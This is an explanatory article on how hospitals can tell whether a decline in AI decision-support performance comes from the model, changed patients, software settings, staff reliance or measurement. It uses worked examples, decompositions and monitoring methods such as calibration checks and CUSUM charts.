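# When AI decision support stops helping: telling faults in the tool from changes in its use

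## What does it mean for a decision aid to stop helping?

A decision aid is an AI system that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use decision aids to warn staff about patients who are getting worse, radiologists use them to read scans, and some American judges see a computed risk score before deciding on bail. Sometimes the people using such a tool start making worse decisions than before, or stop benefiting from its advice, and it is often hard to tell why. The model may be out of date, or there may have been a change in the patients, the software around the model, or the habits of the people who read the alerts. Few makers plan to check for these problems. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare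 tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's register had a plan for surveillance after release.

An imaginary hospital uses a warning tool that computes a risk score for each patient from vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts the nurse when the score passes a threshold. Last year the staff caught 80 of every 100 patients who went on to deteriorate, early enough to intervene. This year they catch 70. The nurses suspect the software, the vendor suspects the nurses, and either could be right. But the drop from 80 to 70 doesn't even establish that the tool has stopped helping.

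### Three accuracies

Diagnosing why a decision aid has stopped helping requires comparing three quantities. The *unaided baseline* is how well the same people would decide the same cases without the tool. *Standalone accuracy* is how often the tool's own output is right, regardless of how people use it. *Team accuracy* is how often the final decision is right when a person decides with the tool. The hospital's 80 and 70 describe only part of the team's performance, since a full account would also count false alarms. The unaided baseline on a real ward is well above zero. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, clinicians often notice subtle signs of trouble before the usual early warning scores do, and those scores often detect fewer than 25% of events.

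Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gathered 106 experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the tool alone, and the two together. They call it augmentation when the person with the tool beats the person alone, and synergy when the pair beats both the person alone and the tool alone. On average they found augmentation but no synergy. Two of their examples, which share a design, show that the tool's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether there is synergy. The tool was right 73% of the time in both. People who looked for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the tool, while people who classified pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the tool. The tool helped in both tasks, but people in the hotel task would have done better still by accepting every suggestion.

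These averages come mostly from beginners. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same studies and found that the typical one ran for a single session of about 30 trials and never showed participants the right answers. The averages are therefore weak evidence about a ward in its second year with a tool.

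For a hospital that has to keep a clinician in charge, the relevant baseline is how well the clinician does without the tool. The minimum standard in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) is that people with AI help should do better than people without it, or at least no worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "impairment" for assistance that makes decisions worse than this baseline. A tool helps to the extent that the clinician does better with it than without it, and it stops helping when that difference disappears.

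The margin can disappear while team accuracy holds steady. Suppose that last year the staff would have caught 70 of the 100 patients unaided, which made the tool worth ten patients. The hospital then puts more nurses on each ward, and unaided staff would now catch 80. If the team still catches 80, the tool adds nothing, and nobody who watches only the team figure will notice. The opposite can happen as well. In the fall from 80 to 70, this year's patients may simply be harder, with signs that appear later. If staff alone would catch only 60 of them, the tool is worth ten patients, exactly as before. (Dividing a decline between tool and user takes some further arithmetic.)

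The baseline also has to be current, but the figure a hospital has on file usually dates from before it bought the tool. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with software that points out possible polyps. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after its removal. The software appears to add 7.6 percentage points when measured against the old baseline and 3.2 against the newer one. Neither estimate is reliable, because the patients differed between periods; the last period had more people with symptoms and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, unaided detection was about the same after the software's removal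 as before its introduction.

### The same patient without the alert

The unaided baseline relies on an idea statisticians call *potential outcomes*. For each patient there are two possible decisions, the one the nurse makes after seeing the advice and the one the same nurse would have made at the same moment without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write these as D(1) and D(0). If the two differ, the advice caused the difference. Only one of them happens, so nobody can observe the tool's effect in a single case.

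Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, work through an example with invented numbers. Restated for 1,000 patients, the example has a doctor reading scans with an AI system, and 200 of the patients have cancer. The doctor would find 135 of the cancers with or without the AI and would miss 30 either way. The doctor finds another 25 only because of the AI, and misses 10 only because of it. The total found is therefore 160 with the AI and 145 without it, a net gain of 15 that results from 25 patients being helped and 10 harmed.

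A hospital that judges a tool by the incidents people remember can underestimate how much it helps. Reviews tend to follow missed cancers and rarely follow correct diagnoses. For their illustration, Lehner and Yeo assume that reviews uncover 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI and 1% of those found because of it. Under these assumptions, a tool that helps on balance has eight documented failures and almost no documented successes.

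Researchers can estimate what people would have decided without a decision aid. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had trivia teams commit to an answer before seeing any AI suggestion, then measured how often a team ignored good advice (3.9%) and how often it gave up a right answer for a bad suggestion (1.7%). The first answer is a less reliable baseline on a hospital ward, since a nurse who knows that advice is coming may put less effort into it. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead randomly assigned which bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, came with a computed recommendation. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when they had not seen it and about 76% when they had. The rate of wrong decisions did not change, so people can follow a tool more often without deciding any better.

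### What may have changed

The hospital has at least seven explanations to weigh, and they call for different repairs.

| What changed | On the ward | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The vendor ships a new version that scores patients differently | Test the new version on local patients; go back to the old one if it does worse |
| The cases | A new disease or treatment alters which signs precede deterioration | Recalibrate or retrain on recent patients; suspend alerts in the meantime if necessary |
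| The product layer | An update breaks a laboratory feed, or someone raises the alert threshold | Restore the feed or the setting; leave the model alone |
| Reliance | Nurses dismiss alerts after many false ones, or stop checking patients who have no alert | Cut false alerts; show staff how past alerts turned out |
| The purpose | Managers start using the score to decide who can go home | Stop that use, or test the tool for it |
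| Unaided skill | Staff lose practice at spotting trouble themselves, or experienced nurses leave | Practice without the tool; teaching; staffing |
| The measurement | The hospital adopts a new definition of deterioration | Recount both years under one definition |

*Model drift* is a fall in a deployed model's accuracy over time. It usually belongs in the row for cases, because the model itself may not have changed since the hospital bought it. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their link to the outcome stays the same, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons, while the signs that go with it stay the same. In concept drift, the link changes, so the same readings now indicate a different risk. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical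 Presence Shift* (2025) adds a case in which the patients are the same but staff change what they record and when. For example, if a ward goes from four-hourly to eight-hourly blood pressure checks, the model receives fewer readings for the same patients.

The *product layer* is everything between the model and its user: settings, prompts, data feeds and the screen. It can matter as much as the model, and so can the way performance is measured. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a widely used warning model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 31,951 hospital stays. They measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it; 0.5 is no better than chance. When they used each patient's highest score, the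 AUC was 0.86. When they checked hour by hour whether the scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, it was 0.62. When they also muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do in some form, it fell to 0.53. A hospital that switched from the first method to the hourly one between annual reports would see a sharp drop in AUC even if nothing had gone wrong on the ward.

*Reliance* is the extent to which a user's decision follows the tool's output. Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Deskilling* is a fall in unaided performance caused by earlier use of the tool. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* attributes it to reduced independent practice. Direct evidence is thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found one study, from Poland, in which experienced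 doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. The study compared the three months before with the three months after, so a change in season or patients could explain some of the fall. The Norwegian trial found no deskilling.

Deskilling can make the tool look better by lowering the baseline. If the tool causes unaided catches to fall from 70 to 60 while the team using it stays at 80, the margin doubles from 10 to 20. Today's baseline is still the right one for deciding whether to switch the tool off tomorrow. But to judge whether adopting it was wise, the hospital would need to know how well its staff would be doing now if they had never used it.

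Real declines don't always fit one row. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it now receives, because Covid had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), published a few months later with one author in common, was more cautious about the cause. Daily alerts had risen by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. But hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so a sound model would also have flagged a larger share of them. Wong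 and colleagues did not check the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from the alert counts whether the model was failing or responding correctly to sicker patients.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for the human side come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on automation in general. They define *use* as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation, commonly because of false alarms. *Abuse* is designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

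Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" to mean relying on a tool too much, so a nurse can misuse a warning tool in their sense while using it for exactly its intended purpose. In everyday speech, misusing a tool means applying it to something it was not made for, such as using a deterioration score to decide discharges. The terms "over-reliance" and "use outside the intended purpose" distinguish the two.

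Their explanation of disuse has held up well. They argue that false alarms become too frequent when designers set the threshold without considering how rare the condition is. The sepsis model that Tuttle and colleagues tested is an example. At the vendor's suggested starting threshold, it flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and about 12% of the others. Because sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of stays, 1,000 stays would produce roughly 20 true alerts and 120 false ones. Nurses who come to ignore such a tool are showing *alert fatigue*, a declining response to warnings after receiving many of them, but the fault is not entirely theirs.

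### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If the nurses in the imaginary hospital have stopped reading alerts and management wrongly decides that the model is out of date, retraining will take time and money and alter a model that was working, and the nurses still won't read the alerts. Retraining may also do damage. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation, built on 130,000 critical care admissions, in which predictive models in use could impair their own later performance and that of other models. Such models draw on patterns of care, and staff who act on predictions change those patterns, so a model retrained on new records from a ward with alerts also learns from the alerts' effects. Management is more likely to retrain a working model when the problem is diagnosed too loosely. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, class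 radiologists' over-reliance as dataset shift and list recalibrating or retraining the model as a remedy, along with better education for clinicians, but retraining seems unlikely to help a radiologist who has stopped looking.

The opposite error, teaching staff to trust a model that has gone wrong, is probably worse, because it removes the one check the hospital had. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations of the AI's output gave no significant protection. The paper also points out that a technically correct output can do harm, depending on how it is used in the workflow.

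A case in Scientific American shows how that might happen. A hospital's AI system flagged a woman for sepsis, and the charge nurse told a colleague, Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, warning that the fluids could end up in her lungs. Whether or not she had sepsis, the routine response was dangerous for her. A log that records only whether staff followed each alert would count Hart's refusal as an override, the same as a tired nurse's dismissal of a true alarm, and a campaign to raise compliance would discourage both.

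## How much of a decline can be assigned to the tool and how much to the user?

An override log becomes more useful once the hospital adds how each case turned out. It can then separate the cases the tool got right from those it got wrong, and look at how often the final decision was right in each group. Team accuracy, T, follows from three numbers:

T = a·r + (1 − a)·w

Here a is the tool's standalone accuracy, r is the chance that the final decision is right when the tool is right, and w is the chance that the final decision is right when the tool is wrong. A nurse who always follows the tool has r = 1 and w = 0, so T equals a. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write the same sum for yes-or-no decisions as "correct adherence" plus "correct overriding".

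Another way to group the cases is by whether the user accepts or rejects the advice, as *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) does. In its example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user alone 60%, but a user who considers the advice and rejects it has less time left and is right only 40% of the time. A user who accepts half the advice at random is right 55% of the time, which is worse than having no aid. This grouping helps someone decide whether to consult an aid at all. It's less useful for diagnosing a decline, because the accuracy of accepted advice depends on both the tool and the user's skill in choosing what to accept.

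### A fall of five points

Suppose the imaginary hospital's tool was right in 90% of cases last year, with r at 0.96 and w at 0.50. Then T = 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.914. This year a is 0.84, r is 0.97 and w is 0.30, so T = 0.84 × 0.97 + 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.8628, and team accuracy has fallen by 5.12 percentage points. These figures cover all decisions, including correct decisions to leave a patient alone, so they aren't comparable with the earlier 80 and 70 catches per 100 deteriorating patients.

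The tool made more errors this year than last, and staff caught a smaller share of them. Per 1,000 cases, staff corrected 50 of 100 tool errors last year and 48 of 160 this year. The number of corrections alone would not show this decline in the share caught, because it barely changed. The rate at which staff follow the tool also barely changed, from 91.4% to 92.7% for yes-or-no decisions.

The hospital can find the tool's share of the fall by starting from last year's figures and changing only a. T drops by 2.76 points to 0.8864, and then changing r and w lowers it by another 2.36 points. But the hospital could just as well change r and w first.

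| Order of change | Points assigned to the tool | Points assigned to use |
|---|---|---|
| Tool first, then use | 2.76 | 2.36 |
| Use first, then tool | 4.02 | 1.10 |
| Average of the two | 3.39 | 1.73 |

The order matters because the harm from a tool error depends on whether anyone catches it. Each point of standalone accuracy that the tool loses lowers team accuracy by r − w points. A six-point loss therefore lowers team accuracy by 2.76 points with last year's staff (r − w = 0.46) and by 4.02 points with this year's (r − w = 0.67). The tool's decline alone would have lowered team accuracy by 2.76 points, and the change in use alone by 1.10. The remaining 1.26 points were lost only because both happened, mostly through extra errors that last year's staff would have caught.

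The average in the bottom row is the *Shapley value*, which comes from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. In economics, *ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality* (2019) applies the rule to changes in the relative pay of skilled workers, because the answer would otherwise depend on the order of the steps. With two factors, the rule splits the joint 1.26 points equally. The equal split is a convention that gives both orders the same weight, and nothing in the hospital's data supports it.

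*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) presents the case for leaving the joint part undivided. Instant coffee needs both powder and water, so it makes little sense to credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever was added last. Under this approach, the hospital would report 2.76 for the tool, 1.10 for use and 1.26 for their joint effect.

Sometimes the purpose of the calculation determines which order to use. A manager choosing a repair wants to know how much each one would recover, starting from the hospital's current performance. Restoring the tool alone would recover 4.02 points, and restoring last year's use alone would recover 2.36. Averaging the two orders gives neither figure. The two recoveries add up to more than the whole decline because either repair also removes the joint part.

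Averaging can also hide a disagreement about sign. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard method for splitting a gap between two groups, such as a difference in death rates between two hospitals, into a part that comes from the patients and a part that comes from their care. The analyst must choose one group as the reference. The researchers compared men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care data. Switching the reference reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with a linear model and in 76 with a pretrained transformer, though only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level. They advise reporting the results with each group as the reference.

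The same thing can happen in the hospital's figures. Suppose r had risen to 0.99 instead of 0.97, meaning the staff had become much more deferential. This change in use would have raised team accuracy by 0.70 points with last year's better tool and lowered it by 0.68 with this year's. The average is almost zero, even though the staff's behavior would have changed a lot.

Sampling error is another problem, especially for w, which is estimated only from cases the tool got wrong. At 1,000 independent cases a year, the 1.73 points assigned to use have a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 3.9, so a hospital of that size couldn't be confident that use had contributed to the decline at all. The hospital would also need a log that links each output to the final decision and the outcome.

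### The same users facing different errors

Even with unlimited data, the split would be only an accounting of the decline, not proof of what caused it. It assigns a to the tool and r and w to the users, but w also depends on what kind of mistakes the tool makes.

Suppose staff always catch 70% of the tool's obvious errors and 10% of its subtle ones. Last year two thirds of the errors were obvious, so w was ⅔ × 0.70 + ⅓ × 0.10 = 0.50. This year one third are obvious, so w is ⅓ × 0.70 + ⅔ × 0.10 = 0.30. This accounts for the whole fall in w in the worked example, with no change in the staff. Per 1,000 cases, obvious errors fell from 67 to 53 and subtle ones rose from 33 to 107, which could happen after an update that removed some glaring mistakes and introduced many plausible ones.

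In the averaged split, the fall in w accounts for a loss of 2.60 points, and the small rise in r gives back 0.87, which is how use came to be charged with 1.73. If the fall in w really belongs to the tool, the tool's share becomes 5.99 points and the users' contribution is a gain of 0.87. The identity holds exactly in both cases, so the three numbers can't show which account is true. (Dividing the fall in a among kinds of data shift is a separate problem, with its own methods.)

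A loss of skill could produce the same numbers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) models a user who forms an opinion, sees the tool's advice and may switch when the two disagree. For yes-or-no questions, w is then the chance that the user was right at first, multiplied by the chance of sticking to that answer against wrong advice. In the ten datasets the paper analyses, people stuck to a right answer 80% of the time. If the hospital's staff do the same, a w of 0.50 means they would be right unaided in 62.5% of the cases the tool gets wrong, and a w of 0.30 means 37.5%. So w could fall because nurses had become worse at recognising deterioration, even if they deferred no more readily than before, and telling them to trust the tool less would then not address the cause.

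Final decisions alone don't show how much of a decline comes from the tool and how much from the user. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when a user's first judgement matches the advice, since the user may have reached the same answer independently. Much of a high r may be this kind of agreement.

The hospital can partly address the problem by classifying the tool's errors by how obvious they are and comparing catch rates within each class. The classes must not depend on the staff's responses, so they could be assigned, for example, by a panel that rates each error without knowing whether anyone caught it. Otherwise an error is classed as obvious because someone caught it, and the catch rate for obvious errors means very little.

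Use may also have changed because the tool did. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people over-relied on highly accurate automation and under-relied on less accurate automation, and warn that reliance may depend on the quality of the advice. If nurses dismiss more true alerts this year because the tool has been wrong more often, r falls and the calculation assigns the loss to use, even though the tool caused it.

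### Comparing users with an ideal chooser

Another way to judge users is against the best anyone could have done with the same information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares them with an ideal chooser who sees the case, the user's own first answer and the tool's answer, and picks one of the two answers. The chooser knows how often each source is right in cases like this one but doesn't know the outcome, so users aren't judged purely by hindsight. A nurse who follows advice that had a 90% chance of being right has decided sensibly even when the advice turns out wrong, although the case counts against her in w.

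An invented example shows the steps. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the nurses' first answers match the tool's in 800, and 760 of those shared answers are right. In each of the other 200, either the nurse or the tool is right. The tool is right in 90% of the 120 disagreements with complete laboratory results, but in only 25% of the 80 with some results missing. The nurses' final answers follow the tool in 160 of the 200 disagreements.

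| Quantity | Who follows the tool, and when | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Someone who always uses the better single source, here the tool | 888 |
| Actual performance | The nurses, in 110 complete and 50 incomplete cases | 895 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | An ideal chooser who must also follow the tool 160 times, and does so in all 120 complete cases and 40 incomplete ones | 908 |
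| Rational benchmark | An ideal chooser with no such limit, in the 120 complete cases only | 928 |

The nurses make 33 fewer right decisions than the ideal chooser. Twenty of these are the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the tool in 80% of disagreements when the best rate is 60%. The other 13 are the *discrimination loss*, which they would still have at the best rate because they follow the tool in some of the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the two sources could add, here 928 − 888 = 40, to get 50% and 32.5%.

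The framework compares conditions within an experiment, but a hospital could compute the same quantities for two different years. It should then compare numbers of decisions rather than ratios, because the divisor may also change. If the rational benchmark fell, even an ideal chooser would be doing worse, which would point to a change in the tool, the cases or the nurses' own first answers. This comparison partly solves the problem of changing errors. If nothing in the record reveals the new errors, the ideal chooser misses them too and the benchmark falls. But if the signs are in the record and are just hard for a person to notice, the discrimination loss rises, and the nurses appear to have become worse when only their task has become harder.

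### Three experiments, analysed again

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, and in one of them it identified a different problem from the one first suspected. In that experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so r rose while w fell, with no significant gain overall. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. In the new analysis, participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal chooser would, but the reliance loss was very small. Most of the gap was discrimination loss, meaning that people accepted the advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

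In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, barely better than chance. The ideal chooser did only slightly better than the AI alone, so participants could add almost nothing to the AI's accuracy, and they did worse than the AI in every condition that Guo and colleagues examined. Participants who were told the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those shown a heatmap of important words, but a smaller discrimination loss.

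In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others saw it only after making their own. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that participants who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, which partly offset each other.

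The size of these losses depends on how one estimates the ideal chooser, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right "in cases like this one" when every case is different. In the main analysis, the chooser is fitted to the outcomes of the same cases it then decides, so it has something close to hindsight and makes users look worse than they should. Guo and colleagues checked their results by grouping similar cases, which gives a lower bound on the benchmark, and their conclusions held.

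Berger and colleagues, whose ten datasets include the hotel reviews and the arrest predictions, separate willingness to take advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad. When users disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The small gap between these rates indicates that users were poor at telling good advice from bad. The low rates also indicate that they relied on the AI too little, since it was right in most disagreements. For the hotel reviews, simply taking more advice would have helped. Which of the two problems causes the larger loss seems to vary by task, so a hospital can't rely on someone else's experiment to identify it.

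### Objections and extensions

The framework needs the user's own answer from before the advice appeared, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions have no such step. Asking for a first answer can also change the result, because people may anchor on it. Most research still depends on this step. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them collected a first answer before showing the advice. The measures differed enough to make comparison hard.

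Users who do worse than an ideal chooser aren't necessarily at fault, either. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can blame a loss on biased judgement only if participants had the information a rational person would need, including how the experiment would score their answers. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions with AI, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. By the same reasoning, nurses who have never seen the tool's error rate on patients with missing results can hardly be blamed for not allowing for it.

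The opposite difficulty arises when users know more than the analyst. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) notes that the ideal chooser's score is an upper limit only if the data include everything relevant that the person could see. A nurse may notice that a patient looks grey, which no data field records. Without that information, the ideal chooser's score is too low and the loss is understated. The paper partly addresses this by giving the ideal chooser people's decisions as evidence, since whatever they noticed should have influenced those decisions.

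Two equally accurate tools can also help the same users by different amounts. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 421 people estimate house prices with one of two models, whose average errors were 14.30% and 14.51%. The first model used two features that participants saw only under obscure labels, so its predictions gave them more new information. It cut their average error by 6.24 percentage points, against 5.96 for the other. That difference is small and the intervals overlap, but when an added explanation highlighted where the model provided new information, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31. A change in the information a tool provides can therefore alter r and w while a stays the same.

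*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* offers a theoretical reason why the user's share of a decline may depend on the tool's data. It defines the benefit of assistance as the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using the AI badly. One source of the penalty is *correlation neglect*, treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it draws on facts the person already has. A doctor who is alarmed by a blood test, and then takes an alert based on that test as confirmation, counts the test twice. In the model, when the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, the penalty can exceed the value of what the AI adds, and people decide worse with the AI than without it. If a vendor retrained the hospital's tool to use more of what nurses already read on the chart, double counting could increase even if the nurses handled advice exactly as before.

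## How can model drift be established when users act on the predictions?

The calculations so far treated the tool's standalone accuracy as known. On a working ward, this accuracy is hard to measure because nurses act on the alerts and their actions change which patients deteriorate. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a crisis, the record shows an alert with no crisis after it, just as it would after a false alarm.

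### Different patients or different risks

Covariate shift (a different mix of cases) and concept drift (a changed relation between inputs and outcomes) can both lower a model's accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of simple cases and 30% of complex ones, and complex cases rise from 20% to 40% of the total. If the model does as well as before on each kind of case, its overall error rate rises from 14% to 18%. If the hospital instead measures 22%, the other four points come from a change in the error rates on simple cases, complex cases or both.

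Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, give an example of a change in the mix of patients a model is applied to. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In the first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136. The hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader population, in which true cases were rarer. Among the kind of patients the model had covered from the start, the number was 22.

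A change in treatment can alter the relation between a model's inputs and outcomes. Suppose a model predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery from facts such as age, sex, smoking and blood tests. If anaesthetists change how they give anti-nausea drugs, a patient with the same recorded facts has a different risk, and checking patients' characteristics would not reveal the change.

### What the usual checks can miss

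The easiest check is to compare this month's inputs with those from a period when the model worked well. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on stored chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts. Some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the monitoring platform used. At one trust, the software flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, and about 90% of those had a real quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. The study didn't test whether the two AI products read those images less accurately. Input checks typically raise alarms about some changes that don't affect accuracy, and they miss changes in how inputs relate to outcomes.

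A second check follows the tool's outputs. Luis and colleagues counted how often each product reported each finding, adjusted for the patient's age and sex, and got drift signals for three findings with one product and one with the other. As with the pandemic rise in sepsis alerts, such counts can't show whether the product had changed or the patients had. Some signals may also be chance, since the researchers ran many charts without correcting for their number. And a tool that flags the usual share of patients, but the wrong ones, passes this check. (The second trust has no results for either check, because the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it.)

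Once outcomes are available, a hospital can check *calibration*, which is whether predicted risks match observed rates. About 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the event. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients by risk, but their predicted risks drifted away from the true rates. A hospital that watched only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed the drift. Averages can also mislead, because predictions that are too high for some patients and too low for others can cancel out.

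*Control charts* help decide whether a run of bad results is more than bad luck. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small discrepancies. For each patient, the hospital could take the predicted risk and subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. With a well-calibrated model, the sum fluctuates around zero. If the model predicts 40% and only 30% of patients have the event, the sum rises by 0.1 per patient on average, reaching about 10 after 100 patients and 40 after 400. Random variation grows more slowly, to roughly 5 and 10, so a persistent error eventually stands out. The chart raises an alarm when the sum crosses a limit set to keep false alarms rare. It uses the largest sum over all possible starting points, so good results from last year don't hide bad ones from this year. But it only detects that something has changed, and a small or recent decline may not have raised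 the sum enough to trigger an alarm.

The hospital can also keep a frozen copy of the model and score new cases with it once their outcomes are known. If the frozen copy does worse than it used to, a change of version can't be the reason. To detect changes in the tool itself, the hospital can run old cases through the current version. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and gave a different answer 25.5% of the time. Neither test shows whether the outcomes would have been the same if staff had ignored the predictions.

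### When a good alert looks like a false alarm

*Performativity* is the effect a prediction has on the outcome it predicts when people act on it. Suppose the patients a tool flags have a 50% risk of deteriorating if untreated, and treatment halves that risk to 25%. In the first year, clinicians treat 20% of flagged patients, chosen without regard to risk. The share of flagged patients who deteriorate is 0.20 × 25% + 0.80 × 50% = 45%. The next year, clinicians trust the tool more and treat 80% of flagged patients, so the share falls to 0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 50% = 30%.

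The tool's *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who have the event, has dropped from 45% to 30%. Its calibration also looks worse, because the model still predicts 50%. Yet the model has not changed, and 15 more patients in every 100 flagged have avoided a crisis. Conversely, if clinicians lose interest in the alerts, the tool appears more accurate.

In the last year of Vanderbilt records that Davis and colleagues examined, readmissions may have begun to fall below the number predicted by another of the hospital's models. The hospital may have become better at keeping patients well, or the model's predictions may have become too high. The ratio of observed to predicted readmissions can't distinguish between these explanations.

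If the hospital in the worked example retrained its model on the new records, the model would learn that flagged patients have a 30% risk. These patients would no longer trigger an alert if the threshold were 40%, even though their risk without treatment is still 50%.

Performativity can also make a model look better, because acting on a prediction can help make it come true. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because a model had rated that patient at high risk of readmission.

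### Looking only at untreated patients

Checking for drift in untreated patients alone works only if clinicians choose whom to treat without regard to risk. They do so in the example, where untreated patients deteriorate 50% of the time in both years, but real clinicians tend to treat the sickest first.

Suppose half of the 100 flagged patients have an untreated risk of 80% and the other half 20%, so the average is still 50%. If clinicians treat the 20 patients most at risk, 42.5% of the 80 untreated patients deteriorate. If they treat the 80 most at risk, the 20 untreated patients are all low-risk, and 20% of them deteriorate. The rate among untreated patients more than halves, again with no change in the model.

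Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show when a hospital can use untreated patients anyway. Their method compares patients with the same predicted risk instead of lumping all of them together. If the model correctly gives half of the flagged patients 80% and the other half 20%, untreated patients at each score will have the event at the expected rate, however many others the staff treat. One of two assumptions has to hold:

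- Among patients with the same prediction, and any other recorded facts that the analysis includes, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. Statisticians call this *conditional exchangeability*.
- Clinicians do use information that isn't in the record, but the resulting bias stays the same over time. If untreated patients with a score of 50% have always had an event rate of 42%, a fall to 32% still reveals a ten-point change.

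The second assumption is weaker, but a growing response to alerts could easily break it. If nurses can see which patients look grey and start treating more of them, the untreated group becomes healthier and the bias grows. In the paper's simulations, the worst case occurred when clinicians changed how they chose patients just as the model declined, which reduced the chance of detecting the decline by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this timing unlikely, since clinicians would have to know exactly when the model got worse.

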